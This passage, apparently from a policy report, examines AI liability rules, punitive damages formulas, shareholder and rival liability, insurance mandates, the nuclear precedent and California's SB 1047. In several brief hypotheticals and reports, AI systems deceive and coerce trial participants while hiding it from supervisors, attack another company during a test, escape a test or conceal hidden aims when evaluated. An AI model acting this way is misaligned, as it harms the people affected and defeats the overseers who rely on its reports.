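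Courts sometimes demand less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case that Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor. On proving fault, the law professor Anat Lior argued in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining its software.

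Ramakrishnan would turn this into a general rule. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, or clearly broke a reasonable expectation of safety, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness. The developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The rule would help in cases where a chatbot had encouraged suicide, but not where victims cannot tell which model was involved.

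The threat of lawsuits could encourage a developer to release an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, even though this is the riskier form of release. An attacker who uses a model through the developer's own service may leave a record there, but one who downloads the model can run it privately and leave no such record. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage safety research, because a report on a newly discovered danger may become evidence that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan worries about this more in AI than in other industries, since the public relies on developers to discover most of the dangers.

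Some contributions to an accident are too indirect for a lawsuit to address. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush and release something harmful. Meta would have increased the danger, but a court could not plausibly hold it liable.

### Harm that comes late or leaves nobody to sue

Suppose a model writes software with a hidden flaw that criminals discover twelve years later. By then, the venture funds that paid for the model will probably have sold their shares and returned the money to their own investors. If buyers had expected lawsuits, they would have paid less for the shares, which would give the funds a reason to care about the flaw, but buyers cannot lower their offers for a danger that nobody has noticed.

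Owners can also close a company and divide its assets before the victims come forward. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that state laws commonly let victims sue the former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves. If a harm takes longer to appear, its victims may have nobody to sue. This risk is greater with small companies than with one like Google, whose owners want to keep its valuable business running.

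Lawsuits could not compensate victims of the worst disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, the claims would bankrupt almost any developer. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it. Weil calls such dangers uninsurable, and his liability proposals try to make developers pay, before a disaster happens, for creating them.

### Strict liability

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they do to blasting, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also argues that strict liability would encourage new safety research. Under negligence, a developer can usually avoid liability by adopting the precautions its rivals already use. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would gain from inventing a better safeguard.

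The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill along these lines for state legislatures. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make a developer strictly liable if its models:

- killed at least 100 people or seriously injured at least 500, in one event or over twelve months;
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure; or
- did more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months.

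The draft covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If several such developers contributed to a harmful model, victims could collect full damages from any of them, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model. Developers could not use contracts to pass these costs on to customers.

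The bill exempts passive investors and lenders, as well as cloud providers that do not materially shape the model. A company that funded a developer would become liable only if it managed the day-to-day development, testing or release of models. Investors could therefore still lose only what they had put in. Strict liability alone would not change the decision in the early-launch example, because shareholders gained $8.9 billion from launching early even though a court was certain to order full compensation.

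Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. His example is a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, add the cost of the precautions to the average cost of a disaster.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's average total cost under strict liability | Average total cost to everyone |
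|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4.0 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Comprehensive precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose basic ones, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing after a disaster if it had taken reasonable care. If a court considered advanced precautions reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million for them, since basic ones would cost it $60 million on average.

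However, a court that applied Learned Hand's test accurately would require comprehensive precautions, because the extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then choose basic precautions under either rule, since $60 million is still less than $200 million. With the same costs and risks, it would take comprehensive precautions under negligence if its assets exceeded $30 billion, and under strict liability if they exceeded $37.5 billion. Negligence therefore has only a small advantage here, unless courts accept less than ideal care or give some credit for partial improvements.

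Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could make directors and senior managers personally liable for some catastrophes. They might have to pay if the developer had not hired independent evaluators, or had left out a safeguard that a comparable rival used and that might have prevented the harm. Managers would then have a strong reason to copy the most careful developer. But they might arrange for the company or its insurers to pay for them, as Boeing's insurers did for its directors, so the law would have to limit such arrangements.

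### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes using lawsuits over small accidents to make developers pay for the risk of large ones. Courts normally award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but Weil would have them also do so when an accident showed that a developer had created a risk of something much worse.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 for their own injuries.

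Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, calculated by multiplying their probability by their cost.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total harm that the developer should have expected from accidents it could pay for.
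- EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injuries would halve the risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of the same measure across all the accidents that the developer could pay for.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. The only other possible accident is a related one, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 million of harm, so CT is $50,000. If the smaller accident happens, the victims' combined loss, CP, is $50 million, which is 1,000 times CT. EP and EA are equal because there is only one type of smaller accident. The victims therefore receive $10 million × 1,000 × 1 = $10 billion in punitive damages. Before releasing the model, the developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of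 having to pay that $10 billion, so its expected punitive damages are $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe that it would otherwise have ignored.

The result depends on measuring CT before the accident. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but also suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In this example, that would raise CT to $50 million and cut the award to $10 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $10,000. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial example would likewise be large enough only if an accident like that was certain to happen.

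The proposal also works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover disasters costing 1,000 times as much as a developer could insure. With only ten per catastrophe, the award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, nearly the value of all Anthropic's outstanding shares at the IPO price. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause no small accidents first.

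A developer could try to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and it is why he wants courts to give so much weight to EP, the extent to which preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer would save little in punitive damages by stopping its chatbot from giving bad refund advice, because that does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It would save much more by fixing the chatbot's tendency to deceive its supervisors.

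Current law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but he would prefer legislation because developers need to know the rules before they release a model. The abstract of his *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to victims while leaving the developer to pay the same amount.

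Critics can also object that juries would be guessing at tiny probabilities. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe in the example at one in 100,000 and another at one in 10 million, the award could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, even if unstated. A jury at least knows how a particular model failed, and it could use tests of whether the model could cause a catastrophe and how likely it is to try. But he also wants the jury to estimate the risk as it looked before release. Regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can correct a rule that proves too strict, whereas a jury's mistake could bankrupt a developer unless a higher court reduced the award.

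### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay when a company injures people and cannot afford the damages. Each would owe a part of the unpaid amount in proportion to their shares, so someone who owned 1 percent of the company would owe 1 percent of the shortfall, even if other shareholders could not pay. Limited liability would still protect shareholders from debts to banks and suppliers, who, unlike most accident victims, can negotiate terms before they deal with the company.

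This rule would reverse the decision in the early-launch example. With a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion accident, the launch would be worth this much to shareholders on average:

0.99 × $110 billion + 0.01 × ($110 billion − $2,000 billion) = $90 billion

Waiting would leave them with $100 billion. A venture fund with stakes in thirty developers could no longer treat a catastrophe as another failed investment, because it would owe $94.5 billion if it owned 5 percent of this company.

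Most shareholders could not pay their part of the $1,890 billion shortfall after the accident. Someone with $10,000 of shares would owe about $172,000. Under the rule, shareholders would still do better to wait if they expected to pay at least 47 percent of the shortfall. If they expected to pay only 20 percent, they would choose to launch early, which would be worth about $105 billion to them.

Investors would also try to avoid liability. They could lend money to the developer instead of buying shares, or hold notes that convert into shares and delay converting them, as Amazon did with Anthropic for ordinary business reasons. They could own the shares through a company with few other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman describe similar maneuvers to avoid liability under existing law, such as tobacco companies putting dangerous businesses into separate subsidiaries. Shareholders could also sell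 their shares to people with few assets. A law that held liable whoever owned the shares when the developer released the model would stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling afterward, but courts might have to trace those owners many years later.

Collecting from shareholders around the world would also be difficult. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman responded to the legal scholar Janet Cooper Alexander, who argued that state courts would often lack power over shareholders in other places but thought Congress could do more. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, adds that victims might need thousands of separate lawsuits. He would instead impose liability on the people who actually controlled the company when the wrongful act took place, whether or not they owned shares.

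At Anthropic, LoPucki's approach would probably target the founders rather than Google or Amazon, whose shares mostly have no votes. The founders would have a strong reason to be careful, but after a catastrophe their shares might be worth almost nothing, and their remaining wealth could pay only a tiny part of $2 trillion. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule could raise more money because it applies to investors with large assets outside the developer. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the rule's overall merits depend on evidence that is hard to obtain, but think defenders of limited liability should bear the burden of proof.

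### Making rivals share the damages

If a frontier developer could not pay all the damages it owed, Friedman would require the other frontier developers to cover the rest. The idea comes from American funds through which insurance companies pay some of the claims against a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

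If one developer caused $500 billion of harm and could pay only $200 billion, its rivals would split the remaining $300 billion in proportion to risk scores set by officials. Three rivals with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would owe $150 billion, $100 billion and $50 billion. Victims would be better protected, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others. Developers might agree to independent audits or share methods for controlling their models, because making a rival safer would reduce what they might owe. A developer's safety research would still benefit its competitors, but the developer would get back part of what they gained.

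A careless developer might take bigger risks if it knew its rivals would help pay damages. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of assets. Since limited liability already protects a company's owners beyond that point, his plan would add little to this temptation. He also considers asking rivals to pay earlier if the responsible company's bankruptcy would make things worse, for example by sending its staff and technology to a less careful developer. In that case, he suggests, the company could repay its rivals over time.

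The risk scores could weaken the plan if officials based them only on computing power, model size and revenue. A developer that doubled its safety testing would then owe as much as before. It could lower its score by training smaller models, but this might not make them safer. Friedman's approach works best if the score also reflects tests and audits, but that would require much better measures of safety.

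A very large damages bill might bankrupt the careful companies along with the careless one. Five developers worth $100 billion each could not cover $2 trillion of damage, so the industry would still have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded its combined assets. Developers could also move abroad, and those based in other countries could refuse to pay. Companies that stayed might need an antitrust exemption to supervise each other, and Friedman would include one in the law. The plan could slow the race between American developers, but only if they can learn enough about each other's work to notice a danger in time to prevent a disaster.

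### Should users pay instead?

Many people who cause harm with AI do so knowingly. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that these people should normally bear the responsibility. Its paper *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes that courts presume users are liable for what they ask a model to produce. Victims could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for instance if it designed its product to break the law.

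The firm's reasoning is strongest for a general-purpose product that refuses illegal requests by default but can be tricked into answering them. To remove nearly all the risk, the developer might have to block whole subjects or limit everyone to standard questions, which would hurt millions of honest users. The firm also wants governments to give investigators more money and technical skill, so that people who use AI for crimes are more likely to be punished. It accepts that courts may need stricter rules for products used by children or in medicine.

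Other parts of the proposal would limit what victims can recover. It suggests considering a cap on damages and a deadline for lawsuits, counted from when a product goes on sale. The cap would reduce a developer's reason to prevent larger accidents, and the deadline could protect it from liability for harm that appears late. The firm also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. If a fraudster with no money was 90 percent responsible for a $1 million loss and a developer 10 percent, the victim would get $100,000. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, victims of a catastrophe can collect full damages from any one of the developers responsible.

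Andreessen Horowitz acknowledges its financial interest. It says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so a public backlash against unsafe products would hurt it. This gives it a reason to want common and visible harms controlled. But the firm would also profit from lower legal costs at the startups it owns, and in a catastrophe it could lose only what it had invested.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, objects to treating AI like an ordinary consumer product. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he predicts that AI will support much of the economy and resemble energy more than social media. Electricity companies do not normally pay for fraud their customers commit on a computer, and courts could take a similar view of AI developers. Ball still expects some regulation of developers and hopes it will be modest. The comparison works fairly well for misuse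 by customers, but less well when a model attacks another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

Ball also compares AI with other software, whose makers still use standard contracts to avoid paying for many defects, as manufacturers of physical goods did until the mid-twentieth century. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he accepts that some people want to end this practice to improve cybersecurity or protect consumers, but notes that trial lawyers would also gain business. As he says, customers have little power to negotiate these contracts. Outsiders harmed by a model never agreed to them.

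LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California policy, suggests a compromise in which developers and their customers could decide by contract who pays for harm to each other, but could not limit their liability to outsiders. For example, a bank could accept the risk of a faulty chatbot in return for a lower price, but a stranger defrauded with the chatbot's help could still sue. This would reduce lawsuits between companies that can protect themselves, while keeping pressure on developers where ordinary market incentives are weakest.

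### Small developers and investment

Large companies can afford years of litigation, but a startup may go out of business even if it eventually wins. Andreessen Horowitz warns that heavy liability could leave the market to a few rich developers. It also fears that companies would stop publishing open-weight models because they could not control how people used them. The law scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that different liability rules in each state would be especially hard on small developers. He proposes a federal ban on state AI regulation, but Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks this would leave developers with too few rules.

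The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to most startups because few have trained a large enough model. This exemption would be harder to justify if small models became capable of catastrophic harm. Shutting down every small developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would reduce competition, but exempting them would let companies create that danger because they were too poor to pay for the harm. Requiring insurance could be a compromise if insurers were willing to cover the risk.

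Open-weight models are harder to exempt on the grounds that their developers are small, since Meta and other large companies have published them. Ramakrishnan points out that such a model may help hackers but help the people defending computer systems even more. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for those the model prevented. A court deciding a negligence case could weigh both effects.

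Making developers pay for all the harm they cause could also discourage investment in AI that would benefit society. Suppose a new model would bring $30 billion in benefits and $15 billion in expected harm, and the developer would receive $10 billion of the benefits. Society would gain from the model's release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 billion. Weil proposes making the developer pay and subsidizing the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of just over $5 billion would make this release worthwhile for the developer. However, officials would have to estimate the benefits, and a government might introduce the liability without the subsidy.

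Some lawmakers are considering weaker liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill would give developers a reason to publish the reports, but a developer that did so and was careless but not reckless could avoid paying for 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

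## Can insurers make developers safer?

A developer that fears lawsuits can buy liability insurance, which pays damages on its behalf in return for a yearly premium. Because the insurer pays, it has a reason to make the developer safer, but the developer has less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard.

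### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

An insurer can charge careless customers more, require particular safeguards, send auditors or refuse cover. It can also make customers pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible.

Suppose an accident would cause $500 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut the annual chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. The table assumes that victims can always prove their case and that premiums equal the claims the insurer expects.

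| Developer's position | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it pay $3 million for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, could pay $500 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, has only $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Fully insured, insurer can check the safeguard | $5 million off the premium | Yes |
| Fully insured, insurer cannot check it | Nothing | No |
| Insured with a $100 million deductible, insurer cannot check it | $1 million | No |

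Insurance makes the poorer developer safer if the insurer can check its work. If the insurer can't, insurance makes the richer developer less safe. The poorer developer would buy full cover only if the law required it, because the premium and the safeguard would cost it $8 million a year, while staying uninsured without the safeguard would cost it $2 million on average.

The discount also depends on victims being able to sue. If they had only a 20 percent chance of winning, the safeguard would save the insurer $1 million a year, and the discount would be no larger than that. In comments published by LawAI, writers speaking only for themselves criticized a draft report on California policy for suggesting that insurance without liability could make companies bear their costs.

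Insurers may also pay for research that their customers would not. In an earlier example, no developer would spend $1 billion on a safety method that saved each of five developers $400 million. A single insurer covering all five would save $2 billion in claims, so it could afford the research. Trout notes that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and that they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

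Some of the best evidence that premiums can change behavior comes from a study of underground fuel tanks by Yin, Kunreuther and White, which Trout cites. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks and did not charge owners more for risky tanks. After the state closed the fund, owners turned to private insurers, who did charge more for risky tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent. Those insurers could learn from thousands of similar tanks, an advantage AI insurers do not have. Trout also found studies in which insurance was associated with more small, frequent pollution.

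### The cover available in 2026

Most companies hold general liability insurance for injuries and property damage, and many also insure against professional mistakes and cyberattacks. Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI. In 2025, Trout expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots inventing facts, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor. The policies would be much less useful in a catastrophe, since nearly all exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

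Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that many other policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

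CSIS objects that insurers are withdrawing when they could be setting safety standards. But losing cover also removes the moral hazard for a developer rich enough to pay its own damages. Safety suffers more when poorer companies lose cover, because they may keep operating uninsured with nobody checking their work.

Some insurers sell policies made for AI. The startup Armilla, for example, began offering them through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A business might have a claim if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent, when the insurer assessed it, to 85 percent. These policies mostly suit companies that use AI, and their limits are in the tens of millions of dollars.

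Insurers hesitate to offer more coverage because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year. If all the customers depend on the same model, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion in a week. The average cost is the same, but the insurer can safely pay claims out of each year's premiums only if the losses are independent.

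Developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. According to EconoFact, this might not have covered the lawsuits OpenAI faced, and some developers had considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Investors would then bear the losses directly, but no outside insurer would inspect the developer.

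Anthropic has already had a loss larger than its insurance would cover. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and Semafor reported that part of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

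The prospectus also warned that "no single insurer," and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage." These warnings are realistic, since an accident costing $2 trillion would exhaust the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers. Trout puts that capital at about $1.1 trillion, and it also has to cover the country's homes, cars and businesses.

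Even the $20 billion or so that insurers might cover for one company is much less than the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz. Insurance would therefore add little to what victims could collect from the richest developers, and its main value would have to come from making accidents less likely.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout proposes a two-step test for whether insurance will reduce harm. The first step is to ask whether something distorts the customer's decisions about safety in a way an insurer could correct. If the customer already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse. The second step is to ask whether the insurer would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

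He finds the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already push developers to fix common faults. Insurers work hardest on the second step when they have a few large policies and specialize in one industry. People in the business told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Insurers also have to study a large risk before covering it, whereas with small risks they can sell cheap cover and learn the right price from the claims.

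These findings lead Trout to compare two versions of a law requiring developers to buy insurance:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and common ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
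| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for risks such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Insurers allowed | Any, including one the developer owns | Outside insurers with a strong financial rating |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the richest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He expects the narrow version to do more, but insurers probably would not voluntarily offer as much cover as it requires. Based on conversations with insurers, he estimates that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that the market would fail somewhere above $500 million.

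Trout's preferred answer is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Developers could lend it engineers, and any money it saved by preventing accidents would return to them. If they refused to set one up, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool. He expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents. Under either arrangement, one insurer would probably cover every frontier developer, which would give it a reason to pay for shared research.

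Trout works for the insurance company AIUC, which did not fund this research. He and two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist, made a broader case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. AIUC could gain from laws that encourage insurance, but the narrow mandate he proposes would give the new business to a mutual insurer or an insurance pool.

A larger problem is that an insurer providing $2 billion of cover has little financial reason to prevent a disaster costing much more. Suppose a safeguard cut the annual chance of a $2 trillion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year but reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million. A premium discount of that size would not persuade a developer to delay a model worth $10 billion to it.

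The insurer would have more influence by refusing coverage, because a developer that legally needs insurance could not operate without it. But a mutual would be refusing one of its own owners, and each owner would want stricter rules for its rivals than for itself. If the mutual required every member to delay its next model, it could also face the antitrust problem described earlier, so lawmakers might have to authorize such rules explicitly.

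### Schwarcz and Wolff's warning from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have had years of attacks to learn from, but still struggle to tell a well-defended company from a badly defended one. They base premiums largely on easily observed traits such as a company's size and industry. So a company that improves its security may get little or no discount, like the developer in the first table whose insurer could not check the safeguard.

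Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that after a data breach, insurers bring in lawyers who help keep damaging findings confidential. This protects the customer in court but makes it harder for other companies to learn from the attack. If AI insurers did the same after a model escaped from a test, rivals might not learn of a flaw that their own models shared. Strict liability would weaken the motive for secrecy, because hiding evidence of carelessness would no longer help the developer win in court. The developer might still hide evidence of what caused the harm.

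Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk would be very hard, but argues that insurers can require basic precautions without measuring risk precisely. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make it standard. Trout adds that even a crude premium, based on how widely a developer's models are used, could discourage the developer from expanding too quickly.

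He also points out that American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers around $3 billion. This shows that they charged enough overall, partly because their policies had many exclusions, but it is weak evidence that their customers became safer.

Insurers can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but nobody can yet check as confidently whether a frontier model has hidden aims, particularly if it recognizes when someone is testing it. Schwarcz and Wolff argue persuasively against relying on premiums to reward better safety work, but their argument does not rule out insurers enforcing minimum standards that an auditor can verify. These could include secure computer systems, independent testing and prompt incident reports.

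### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies would not build reactors while an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would offer only $60 million of coverage. Congress added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. It later replaced the government's share with payments from the operators.

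Compensation now comes in two layers. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paid in yearly installments of about $25 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability.

The law also simplifies claims. The operator's insurance covers whoever was at fault, including the company that built the reactor, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a very serious accident, operators give up certain legal defenses, and victims generally don't have to prove carelessness.

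A pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides the first layer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what they find, according to Trout. The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, much as Friedman's shared liability would for AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can order a shutdown, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers have improved safety.

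Claims under the arrangement have never come close to its limit. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where operators' liability has no cap, has exceeded 10 trillion yen (roughly $70 billion), more than four times what the American system could pay.

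Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) used this precedent to argue for compulsory insurance and for making frontier developers strictly but not unlimitedly liable for critical accidents. AI would have to resemble nuclear power in several ways for the system to work as well:

- Investigators would have to be able to identify the source. Radiation can usually be traced to a plant, but an AI accident might involve several models and a criminal who used them.
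- Inspectors would need time to learn what makes a system safe. A reactor can run for decades with much the same design, while developers replace their models within months.
- The industry would need enough companies to share the bill. Five developers would each owe more than $3 billion to match the operators' layer. The richest could pay that easily, but smaller ones could not.
- A regulator would have to be able to stop dangerous work, because $16 billion of cover gives insurers too little reason to prevent a far larger loss.

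A cap would also affect a rich AI developer differently. Few nuclear operators could pay $16 billion alone, so the shared fund gives victims of a large accident more than most operators could. Anthropic could pay that amount itself, so the same cap would mainly protect its shareholders.

In the early-launch example, the 1 percent risk of a $2 trillion accident cost shareholders $1.1 billion on average, because the accident would bankrupt the company. If the law capped the company's liability at $16 billion and it survived, the risk would cost them only $160 million on average, giving them even more reason to launch early.

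The remaining $1,984 billion would fall on the victims, their own insurers and taxpayers. Congress has promised to consider further help if damages from a nuclear accident exceed the cap, but has not set aside money for it. For AI, Trout suggests that the government could act openly as the insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risk before any accident. A fair charge for the early launch would be close to $20 billion, enough to make shareholders prefer to wait. But if officials put the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would charge about $2 billion, and the launch would go ahead.

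## What rules has the United States adopted, and how have investors shaped them?

A government can also set rules for AI development instead of relying on lawsuits and insurers. California's legislature passed strict rules in 2024, but the governor vetoed them. California and New York have since adopted laws that mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and the White House and many Republicans in Congress want to override the states' laws.

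### SB 1047's duties and penalties

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

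Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test it and keep records that let other people repeat the tests. The central rule would have banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

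The state attorney general could have sued for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a judge could have compared its protocol with those of rivals with similarly powerful models.

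The bill would have barred developers from using contracts to shift liability to their customers. If affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, a court could have held each of them liable for the whole amount. That provision might have reached a parent company, but probably not a venture fund with a minority stake. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, including strategic investors that sell cloud computing, to identify customers who might be training a covered model and to be able to cut off their access.

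### The fight over SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, campaigned against the bill. They argued that its standards were vague, that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that it would discourage open-weight releases. The $100 million threshold excluded nearly every startup at the time, and the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. The objection about open-weight models was stronger, because the duty of care extended to modified copies and developers cannot supervise copies on other people's computers.

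OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should set the rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with a statement in which current and former employees of frontier developers warn of serious risks from AI.

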